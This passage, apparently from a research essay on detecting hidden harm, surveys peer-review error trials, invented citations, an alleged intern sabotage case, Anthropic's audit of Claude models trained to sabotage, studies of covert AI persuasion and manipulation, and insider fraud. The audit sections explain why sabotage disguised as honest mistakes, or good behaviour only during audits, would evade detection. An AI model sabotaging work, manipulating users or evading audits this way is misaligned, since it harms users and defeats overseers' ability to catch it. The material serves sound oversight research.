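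Godlee and colleagues hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports. Neither measure made a clear difference to how many weaknesses reviewers mentioned. One group didn't know it was in a study and did about as well as the others, so reviewers, at least, did not seem to try harder because someone was studying them. Neither this study nor the one by Baxt and colleagues tested training.

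Training helped slightly in the trial by Schroter and colleagues. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a summary of ten trials, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of the nine major errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7, a difference of about half an error (margin of error 0.2 to 0.9). Cochrane has low confidence in this result, partly because it comes from a single trial. According to ASAPbio, which promotes more open peer review, the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection, so some of the gain may have come from a more critical attitude rather than better judgement.

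A one-sentence instruction had a much larger effect in the code-review experiments, probably because it reminded programmers to think about security. Referees already know that they should look for errors in a study's methods, so a reminder can't add much. Cochrane also found that emails reminding referees to use a checklist probably made little or no difference to how completely papers reported their methods.

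### Mistakes in published AI papers

Trials that plant errors in papers to test human referees are much rarer at AI conferences, but researchers have looked for errors in accepted papers. For *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and the journal TMLR. The checker looked only for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. It flagged at least one mistake in 99% of the papers, and an average of 4.7 per paper.

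The team then checked 316 of the flagged items by hand and confirmed 263 of them (83%). In another test, the team planted 90 mistakes in its members' own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates held for all papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 objective mistakes (4.7 × 0.83 ÷ 0.60).

Most of these mistakes were minor, but the checker labelled some "potentially substantive", meaning that they could change a result, alter its interpretation or mislead a typical reader. It found at least one such mistake in 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers. The team's human reviewers agreed with this label for 62 of 76 confirmed mistakes.

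These figures count mistakes that remained after peer review, so they do not show what share of mistakes referees catch. Nobody knows how many mistakes the referees had already found in these papers, and authors may have introduced new ones while revising. The figures do show how little retractions reveal about errors in published work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* puts retractions at no more than a few per thousand papers, while roughly a quarter to a third of these AI papers contained a mistake that might matter.

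The average number of mistakes flagged in NeurIPS papers also rose, from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices can't explain all of this, because the number rose even when the checker read only the first ten pages. Overworked referees may be part of the reason, since ICLR submissions grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 for 2026. But authors who hurry to meet deadlines may be making more mistakes, so referees could be missing more even if they haven't become worse at catching them.

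### References to papers that do not exist

Reviewers need expertise to spot an incorrect proof, but they have also missed many invented references, which they could have caught just by searching for the cited papers.

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from three major conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025, including their workshops. They used software to find citations with no close match in databases of published work, then checked those by hand. They found at least one invented reference in 20 of 7,236 papers (0.3%) from 2024 and 275 of 10,606 (2.6%) from 2025. The true numbers are probably higher, since they concentrated on citations that were easy to look up and gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

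NeurIPS also accepted papers with invented references. GPTZero, which sells a tool for finding such references, scanned 4,841 papers accepted for the 2025 conference and published 100 confirmed examples from 51 of them. Fortune (2026) reported that at least 53 papers were affected and that each had passed at least three reviewers.

Referees can easily miss an invented reference. The typical paper in the study by Sakai and colleagues had 39 references, and about two thirds of the affected papers had only one or two that the software found suspicious. If one reference is invented and a referee looks up five at random, the referee will find it 13% of the time. If three referees each do this independently, at least one will find it 34% of the time. Looking up all 39 at a minute each would take more than a third of the time that the BMJ's reviewers spent on an entire paper. Sakai and colleagues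 add that referees often have to judge many papers on unfamiliar topics, and that some conferences may penalise them for being late.

Some referees do notice invented references. ACL (2026), one of the three conferences in that study, said that reviewers for its 2026 conference had identified many, which led to rejections. The organisers then ran an automated check on the final versions of the accepted papers, had experts confirm the results, and rejected more than 100 further papers. Many referees had missed errors that software and a short human check could find.

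*Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blog post whose title mocks a lenient response to the NeurIPS cases, raises the question of what one invented reference implies about the rest of a paper. Such a reference is a reason to read the rest more carefully. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors can copy a false entry from a search engine or a reference manager without knowing it, so an invented reference is better evidence of carelessness than of dishonesty. Correct references are only weak evidence that the experiment was sound.

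Some software now checks for deeper errors as well. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The best system's rate is much higher than the human referees' third, but the errors and the field were different, and Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers. A person who spent two minutes on each comment would need about 100 minutes per paper, nearly as long as a BMJ reviewer took for a whole review.

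Combining systems helped so much because only one had to notice each error. Combining them helps less when they vote. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions a panel of nine AI judges whose mistakes overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

### With the code as well as the paper

A reviewer who has a project's code and can rerun its experiments knows far more than a referee who has only the manuscript. Researchers often score this kind of review by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered project is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. In a 2026 study of machine-learning codebases, people who had about two hours and help from AI scored 0.68, which means they could tell altered projects from honest ones better than chance but not reliably.

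### An intern accused of sabotage

Inside a company, the colleagues whose work is sabotaged are often best placed to notice it. In 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, accused a doctoral intern of deliberately interfering with colleagues' model training.

ByteDance dismissed the intern in August 2024 and later sued in a Beijing court. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and a public apology. According to Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024), companies in China often sue employees but rarely sue interns or seek so much money.

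Most of the other details come from ByteDance, which alleged in a lawsuit that the interference took place in June and July and that the intern was unhappy with how the company had allocated resources. The reports predate any ruling.

The scale of the damage is also in dispute. Posts on Chinese social media put the losses at up to $10 million (Fortune, 2024). ByteDance rejected rumours of losses in the millions of dollars, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*. The company said the interference had affected one research project and none of its official projects. ByteDance had reasons to play down the damage in public and to emphasise it in court, so neither its denial nor the $1.1 million it sued for is a reliable measure of the loss.

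How ByteDance noticed the sabotage is not publicly known. Some of the posts alleged that the intern had attended meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless". If that is true, colleagues knew something was wrong before they knew somebody was causing it. This is plausible because training runs also fail for innocent reasons, and people looking for a technical fault may not suspect a colleague. A reviewer can therefore see the harm clearly without recognizing it as sabotage.

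### Auditing a model for sabotage

AI companies face a similar risk from their own models. Anthropic uses Claude to write research code, generate training data and help assess new models, so a model that sabotaged this work could make its successors less safe. Before releasing a model, the company audits it for signs of harmful aims. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of this audit on models with known aims.

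Researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two harmless versions for comparison. The sabotaging models were overt, meaning that the researchers had not trained them to hide their behaviour from an audit. An AI auditing agent ran about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to judge all five.

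The researcher classified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence that each saboteur was a saboteur and less than 50% confidence that each harmless model was. Guessing would get all five right once in 32 attempts, or once in ten if the guesser knew there were three saboteurs, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But because there were only three saboteurs, catching them all is compatible with a true catch rate of only about 30%, even for saboteurs just like these.

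The automated auditor would not have succeeded alone, because its overall report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence got lost when it combined thousands of notes. All five models, including the harmless ones, behaved oddly more often than the Claude models that Anthropic releases, which raised all five models' scores. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Treutlein and colleagues think the automated scores would have been enough if the harmless models had behaved as well as released ones.

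### Why concealed sabotage is a harder test

Some of the saboteurs' actions were plainly destructive, and their written reasoning sometimes stated that they meant to harm Anthropic. Anyone who read this would have recognised the problem, so the audit, like Anthropic's trial of dangerous commands, provides little evidence about harm that looks harmless. The researcher did much better than the testers in that trial, but was an expert who knew that some of the models might be saboteurs.

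A model that hid its aims might leave no such passages. Treutlein and colleagues say that sabotage would be much harder to detect if every instance looked like an honest mistake. No single conversation would then show whether a model was sabotaging its work, so an auditor would have to compare how often different models fail. Suppose an honest model gets 10% of its tasks wrong and a saboteur gets 12% wrong. An auditor would need results from nearly 4,000 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The auditor would also need an honest model of equal ability, and even a clear difference might only mean that one model was worse at the work. The researchers have not seen their automated auditors do this kind of investigation effectively.

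A model might also recognise an audit and behave well until it is over. The saboteurs in this experiment were not trained to do this, so the result can't show how well the audit would work against a model that was.

### Judging a model and judging an action

Even a perfect audit of a model would not tell a reviewer whether a particular piece of the model's work was sabotaged. An auditor can test the model in thousands of situations and needs only a few clear examples of sabotage. If the model openly sabotages one conversation in 200, a set of 2,100 will contain about ten cases. A person who reviews one conversation at random has a 199 in 200 chance of getting one with nothing wrong, and would be right to approve it.

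This makes an audit effective against a model that misbehaves rarely but visibly. Individual actions still need review, because even a model with no harmful aims writes silent defects and draws wrong conclusions, and a model that does sabotage its work might pass the audit. Anthropic also monitors what its agents do, although METR concluded in October 2026 that this monitoring was probably weaker than public evidence had suggested.

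Anthropic could also find out that a model is a saboteur without knowing which of its past work is unsound. If it had used the model for months, it could stop using it that day, but it would then have to decide which of the model's experiments to repeat.

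## Persuasion that people do not notice

An auditor can ask a model thousands of questions and compare its answers. But when a chatbot argues for a view, the only reviewer is often the person it is arguing with, who sees one ordinary message at a time. A persuasive message may also change the opinions its reader would use to assess it, whereas flawed code doesn't affect the judgement of the programmer who reads it.

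A reader can fail to notice that an AI wrote the message, that its purpose is to persuade, or that what it says is wrong. Whether the reader notices is a separate question from whether the message changes their mind or leaves anyone worse off. For example, a shopper may know that the sales assistant earns a commission, buy the coat anyway and be happy with it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A change of mind is therefore not by itself evidence of harm.

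### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's own view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly argued about the policy.

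Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments which assign people to openly persuasive conversations probably overstate the threat to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users to have such conversations. That explains why the 21-point effect may rarely occur in real life, but it doesn't fully explain why the covert effect was so small. Each covert argument may have been weak, or the topic may seldom have come up. Measured in standard deviations, the average covert effect would be about the same if one user in ten had an exchange as persuasive as the open conversation and nobody else moved at all.

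Timing may also have favoured the open conversation. It came after the eight weeks with the ordinary chatbot, so its effect had less time to fade than the effect of a covert argument made in the first week.

The size of the shift doesn't show how many people noticed the slant. Perhaps hardly anyone did, or many people noticed and ignored it. The size also doesn't show how much harm the slant did. A shift of one point could decide a close referendum, but this chatbot argued against each user's own view, so many of the shifts would have cancelled out in a vote.

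### Open persuasion with unnoticed errors

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how much AI can change people's opinions when the persuasion is open. Participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more.

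AI also raised more money than professional canvassers in another experiment, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic, canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence.

Participants knew which policy was under discussion, but the researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was an AI. They mostly failed to notice false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up had a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

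Checking the AI's claims during the conversation would have been very difficult. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which leaves about 23 seconds to read, check and reply to each claim. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims per conversation and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

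When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If the 21-point effect in the eight-week experiment faded in the same proportion, about 3 points would remain, which is still larger than the covert chatbot's effect.

These results show that people changed their minds and missed errors, but they provide much less evidence about whether anyone was harmed. Someone who gave 21 pence more to a children's charity may be glad they did, but someone who came to believe a false claim during the conversation is worse informed, even if their view of the policy later returned to what it was before.

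### Undisclosed comments on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to take part in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. They didn't tell the forum's users or moderators. Posters award a "delta" to a comment that has changed or seriously challenged their view. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments.

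In a draft quoted by iAfrica, the researchers reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, and that users had never raised concerns that AI might have written them. Some users may have suspected it without saying so. Still, this resembles the case of the student who mistook an agent for a human while arguing with it over malicious code.

Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers read each comment before posting it to make sure it was not harmful or unethical. But the main objection was that people had taken part in an experiment without their consent, talking with a machine they took for a person. A reviewer checking the text of a comment for harmful content would not find that problem.

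The dispute that followed was partly about who should have stopped the study. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had warned the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions were not legally binding. Reddit banned the accounts and called the work "improper and highly unethical". The researchers decided not to publish. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its approval but gave the lead researcher a warning.

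In the study's defence, it tested something that a laboratory cannot easily reproduce, because people who know they are in an AI experiment may look harder for AI. The researchers thought their result showed that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. That is useful to know, but it doesn't settle whether they were entitled to run the study this way. The eight-week experiment suggests a less contentious design, in which recruits use a chatbot without knowing what it will argue.

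It is unclear whether the 137 changes of mind did any harm. People come to this forum to hear the other side, so a good counterargument may be what they wanted. They might value it less if the commenter had invented the experience behind it, and that would be hard to check from the comment alone.

### Suggestions while writing

A writing assistant can influence people even when they aren't arguing with anyone. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on the early language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text. The researchers had set it to favour one side.

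The side the assistant took influenced both what people wrote and what they said about social media in a survey afterwards. The writers were reviewing the assistant's work in very small steps, since they could accept each suggested word by pressing a key. A single suggestion in favour of social media can be a fair point, so the slant becomes visible only over many suggestions, and a writer who is thinking about the next sentence has little reason to keep track of them.

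To find out whether people noticed the slant, Jakesch and colleagues asked them whether the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". The answers are hard to interpret, because someone who said yes may have missed the slant or may have noticed it and thought it fair. The question also came after the writing task, and people whose views had moved towards the assistant's would probably find its suggestions more balanced. The study is good evidence that opinions shifted, but it doesn't establish that anyone was worse off, because people reasonably disagree about social media.

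### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured more directly whether shoppers notice persuasion. In the experiment, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

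Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those named books that were sponsored. People who reported no bias scored zero.

| Type of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
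| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them unnoticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Low scores mostly came from users who noticed no bias. When the chatbot promoted the books without hiding or labeling the promotion, 22.3% of users reported a bias, and those users usually named the right books. When it was told to hide the promotion, 14.6% reported a bias.

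Even the 14.6% figure overstates how many people noticed the persuasion. The published averages imply that about 10% of users also reported a bias when the chatbot described every book neutrally. Those reports had some basis, because the sponsored books still came first in that version, but most of the books these users named were not sponsored. Some of the people who reported a bias in the concealed version would probably have reported one even if the descriptions had been neutral.

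Salvi and colleagues also tested for regret by letting participants swap their book for $1. About a third kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with active promotion (very roughly one in seven of those who had kept it), and by 3.2 points in the group with neutral descriptions. Most of those who had first kept their book therefore kept it again, and the promotion caused little extra regret.

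That may be because the sponsored books were no worse than the others. The researchers chose them at random, whereas a real company might promote whatever earned it the most money, including products its customers would otherwise reject.

### Advice towards a worse choice

Harm is easier to measure when one option is clearly worse. Anthropic used such a choice in a 2024 test, in which people played employees of a fictional technology company deciding whether to release a product. They had an AI model to help them and more documents than they could comfortably read. For some participants, Anthropic had told the model to steer them to the wrong decision without raising suspicion. Those participants made the wrong decision more often, but they also found the model more suspicious. People warned to look out for manipulation did better.

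A more recent experiment found fewer signs of suspicion. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people an AI adviser for everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to criticism at work. Each decision had one best option and three inferior ones. One adviser was neutral, and the other two had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option. One of those two also used established influence tactics, but the tactics made little difference to its effect.

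Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports on a study that *PNAS* published in September 2026. In the study, slanted AI advisers increased the share of people who preferred an inferior option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Yet between 76% and 87% of participants called those advisers helpful. In emotional decisions, 86.5% called one slanted adviser helpful, compared with 87.2% for the neutral one.

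A person can find an adviser helpful and still notice its aim, just as someone can learn from a salesman they suspect. But if user dissatisfaction were the only warning sign, there would have been almost no warning in the emotional decisions. The 2024 test asked about suspicion directly and used a different kind of decision, so comparing the two results doesn't show that people have become less suspicious or that models have become better at avoiding suspicion.

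Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used an even clearer measure. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better whatever their taste for risk. A chatbot that recommended the better fund raised the share who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, while one that recommended the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The additional people who chose the worse fund made a mistake by their own standards, though the investment existed only in the experiment.

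### When people know

The chatbot in the study by Greubel and colleagues was just as influential when it appeared to come from a bank with a disclosed interest in the choice. The shoppers who saw "Sponsored" labels had also been warned that the chatbot would promote certain books, and 55.5% still chose one. That was 5.7 percentage points fewer than without the warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Information about who wrote a message may help even less. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Political messages were equally persuasive whether their label credited an AI or a human expert, even though most participants believed the labels.

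Other experiments found that warnings help. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants discussed a British policy with a chatbot that argued for one side. Some first saw a card that disclosed this aim and showed the chatbot's instructions. Disclosing the aim reduced the chatbot's influence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief lesson also helped protect participants from being persuaded.

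One possible explanation is that people can resist persuasion more easily when they already have an opinion. Someone with a view on tax can discount a chatbot's arguments and keep that view, while someone choosing between two unfamiliar funds may follow the advice even if they know it serves the adviser. This is a guess, since the experiments differ in many other ways. People can also notice a bias without correcting for it. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) cites earlier work in which knowing more about AI made people modestly less susceptible but recognising the bias did not.

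### Is unnoticed persuasion more dangerous?

People who don't notice persuasion can't discount it, complain about it or look for a second opinion. They may even come to trust its source more. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The AI argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others. It changed beliefs substantially in both directions, and the participants it had misled rated it more informative and reported more trust in AI. Later corrections reversed the effect, but correcting people requires knowing that they were misled, as the researchers did.

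In the shopping experiment, concealing the promotion made it less persuasive. Compared with neutral descriptions, unconcealed promotion led 34 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book, and concealed promotion led 14 more. Concealment could do little to reduce detection, because 77.7% of people missed the bias even when it was unconcealed, compared with 85.4% when it was concealed. If people who noticed the bias were as easily swayed as those who didn't, about 27 of the 34 would have noticed nothing (34.4 × 0.777), compared with about 12 of the 14 (13.8 × 0.854). Unconcealed promotion would therefore have influenced more than twice as many people without their knowledge.

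The eight-week experiment supports the same conclusion. If only about 5% of users agreed to an open conversation, the average shift on the yes-or-no question would be as large as that from eight weeks of covert argument. On the finer measure of attitudes, about 9% would have to agree. Covert persuasion would have the larger effect only if fewer people agreed. This may be common in politics, where many people avoid arguments. Those who do agree may also be easier or harder to persuade than the participants were.

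So in these two experiments, covert persuasion was less effective than open persuasion, despite being harder to notice. This does not establish a general rule. The chatbot told to avoid notice may have promoted the books less, and one that promoted them as strongly as the open one while staying equally unnoticed would do more harm. In the advice experiments, people also shifted strongly towards worse choices when the adviser hid its aim. The results may differ because people relied more on the source in the advice experiments. Someone who asks a chatbot which fund to buy leaves much of the decision to it, unlike someone who hears an occasional remark about economic policy.

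The effect also has less time to fade when people make a decision only once, such as taking out a loan, because the borrower has already signed by the time they return to their earlier opinion.

Some writers doubt that AI persuasion has had much effect outside experiments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that such powerful technology should have left visible traces by now but has not. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reaches a similar but more tentative conclusion, and warns that AI's persuasive ability is surprisingly hard to measure. For covert persuasion, as for malicious code, a lack of known cases is weak evidence. The small effect in the eight-week experiment is better evidence, because the researchers knew who had received the covert arguments.

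### Reading many conversations at once

A reviewer who reads thousands of conversations can see patterns that no single user sees, but only by measuring the right thing. Users' opinions are a poor choice because small shifts in them are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, a reviewer would need survey answers from about 13,600 users of the slanted chatbot and as many users of an honest one. Knowing those users' earlier opinions would reduce the number, but it would probably still be in the thousands.

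A reviewer could learn much more from the chatbot's answers. Suppose an honest chatbot is equally likely to argue for or against a user's view of a policy. The chance that it would argue against the user in ten conversations in a row is about one in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰). Ten such transcripts could raise serious suspicion if the reviewer also knew what each user had believed.

The reviewer would also have to know which topic to look at. Someone who checked ten conversations on each of 1,000 topics would expect about one topic to look slanted by chance. Checking twenty conversations per topic would almost eliminate these false alarms, but there might not be twenty conversations on a rare topic. A chatbot that routinely offers counterarguments, as some users want, would look the same on every topic.

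User ratings could help reviewers detect slanted advice in some cases. In the financial decisions studied by Sabour and colleagues, 97.5% of people called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 86.8% for one of the slanted advisers. A reviewer who collected about 100 ratings of each would have a good chance of detecting that gap. In the emotional decisions, where the figures were 87.2% and 86.5%, the reviewer would need nearly 37,000 ratings of each. Even a clear gap would show only that one adviser was less popular, which could have many innocent causes.

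The comments from the Zurich experiment show how much it helps an outside reader to know where to look. The forum's users had seen the AI accounts' comments scattered among human ones over four months. After the study became public, Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release an archive of the AI comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used this complete set, already known to be AI-written, to analyse how the accounts had presented themselves and claimed authority.

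Most conversations with chatbots are private, so few outsiders could check them for bias. The company that runs the chatbot has the records, but if it earned money from sponsored books, it would have little reason to look. Salvi and colleagues point out that outsiders will find the system hard to audit without its logs and instructions.

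## Fraud and espionage by trusted employees

An organisation can miss harm caused by one of its own employees for years, even when it holds all the records. Security researchers call someone who does harm with access they were legitimately given an insider. Insiders are a useful comparison for AI agents because most of what insiders do is authorised and the damage often builds up through many small acts. CERT, a security research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, told the House Financial Services Committee that malicious insiders typically do the same things on their computers as they do every day, but with a different intent. A reviewer who looks at one of these actions may see nothing unusual.

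### How long fraud lasts

Since the 1990s, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, has collected cases of people defrauding their employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median case cost $104,000 and lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

| Time before detection | Share of cases | Median loss |
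|---|---|---|
| 6 months or less | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 |
| More than 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 |

Losses grow roughly in proportion to how long the fraud lasts. For every duration band between seven months and five years, the median loss divided by the band's midpoint is about $8,000 to $15,000 a month. This is consistent with people stealing at a fairly steady rate, but each band contains different cases, so the table doesn't track any single fraud over time.

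Senior people also went undetected for longer. The median was 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives, perhaps because fewer people check what a senior person does.

Tips were the first to expose 43% of the frauds, and internal audits 15%. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third came from outsiders such as customers and suppliers. Management review, which is the closest of these methods to a person checking an AI agent's work, was the first to detect only 13%.

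### Why these are not catch rates

The survey includes only detected frauds, so none of these figures shows what share of all frauds is detected. If employers discovered half of all frauds after exactly a year and never discovered the other half, the survey would show a typical duration of 12 months, just as it would if they discovered every fraud after a year.

The shares, including management review's 13%, cover only frauds that somebody discovered. As with other real cases, nobody knows how many went undiscovered.

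ACFE also asked each investigator for the largest case they had worked on between January 2024 and September 2025, which leaves out many smaller frauds. The investigation had to be complete, and the investigator had to be reasonably sure who was responsible, so cases in which an employer noticed a loss but never found the culprit are also missing.

Comparisons between detection methods can mislead for a related reason. Frauds detected by surveillance or monitoring had lasted a median of 6 months, compared with 24 months for those the police reported to the employer. ACFE suggests that active methods can uncover fraud up to four times faster. But by the time the police tell an employer about a fraud, the employer's own checks have usually missed it for a long time, so the police would look slow even if monitoring had no effect on how long frauds lasted.

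Warning signs look more useful in hindsight than they would have been at the time. According to ACFE, 84% of perpetrators had shown at least one of 20 behavioural signs, most often living beyond their means (39%) or having financial difficulties (29%). Investigators reported these signs after deciding who was guilty, and the survey has no comparison group of honest employees. The signs also include divorce and complaints about pay. If one employee in 1,000 were committing fraud and 30% of honest employees showed at least one sign, only about one in 360 employees with a sign would be committing fraud.

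### Small thefts over several years

*Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) examined 80 frauds in the US financial sector from 2005 onwards, using the files of the Secret Service, which investigates financial crime. Insiders committed 67 of them. In 52 of the 80 cases, the perpetrator used access that the organisation had granted at some point, and only six of the perpetrators had technical jobs.

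The researchers could reconstruct the timeline of 47 insider cases. On average, the insider had worked for the organisation for more than five years before starting the fraud, which then went undetected for almost 32 months. ACFE's figure of 12 months is lower partly because it is a median, whereas the 32 months is an average, which a few very long frauds raise. ACFE's duration bands imply an average of very roughly 18 months. The choice of cases may explain some of the remaining gap, since nearly all the insiders in the Carnegie Mellon study had been convicted, whereas employers in ACFE's survey referred only 54% of cases to the police.

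The study's first finding is that criminals who took a "low and slow" approach did more damage and escaped detection for longer. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Frauds that lasted at least 32 months cost $479,000 on average, about 25% more than the $382,750 average for shorter ones, but Cummings and colleagues say the data do not show a definitive correlation. The claim about detection is nearly true by definition, because they identified slow frauds by how long they lasted. Someone who stole small amounts and was caught in the second month would count as a short case.

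The evidence is clearer that the long frauds did less damage per month, which the researchers think may have drawn less attention. The long frauds with a known number of thefts averaged 58, excluding one case with 756. The averages they give imply that they had this number for only about ten cases. If each of 58 thefts had an independent 5% chance of discovery, only about 5% of such frauds would remain undiscovered after all 58 (0.95⁵⁸). With a 1% chance per theft, 56% would. Either each theft was very unlikely to be noticed, or whatever hid the first theft also hid the rest, or these are the few cases from a much larger group that happened to escape discovery for that long.

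A pattern of theft can go unnoticed even when every victim complains. Over three months, a temporary bank employee stole cash deposits worth more than $92,000 from 12 customers. The bank did not investigate until all 12 had complained. One missing deposit could be a clerical error, but twelve probably have a common cause, which someone would notice only by looking at the complaints together.

Audits detected 41% of the frauds for which the researchers knew how they were detected. Customers' complaints and colleagues' suspicions accounted for most of the others, and software detected only 6%. Cummings and colleagues point out that this figure may understate how much fraud software stops, because it may have stopped other frauds before they did any damage. Those frauds would never have reached the Secret Service's files.

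### The spy whose searches nobody checked

Intelligence agencies can fail for years to notice a spy among their own staff, even though they employ people to find spies. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spent most of his career working against Soviet intelligence, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until the FBI arrested him in February 2001. He betrayed dozens of people who were secretly helping the United States, at least three of whom were executed.

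According to the official inquiry, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), Robert Hanssen's colleagues knew him as a devout, strongly anti-Communist father of six. His supervisors considered him a mediocre agent with good technical skills and generally gave him average to favourable evaluations. Nobody evaluated him during his last long posting, six years at the State Department.

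There were warnings, but people dismissed them or took no formal action:

- In the late 1980s, Hanssen disclosed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was interviewing. Colleagues informally tried to restrict his access, and someone told a supervisor, but nobody recorded the breach.
- In 1990, his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about $5,000 in unexplained cash and other suspicions. The two men later remembered the conversation very differently. The inquiry concluded that the supervisor had heard enough to follow up.
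- At the State Department, FBI computer specialists discovered that he had tried to install password-breaking software. He said he had needed it to connect a colour printer, and he suffered no consequences.

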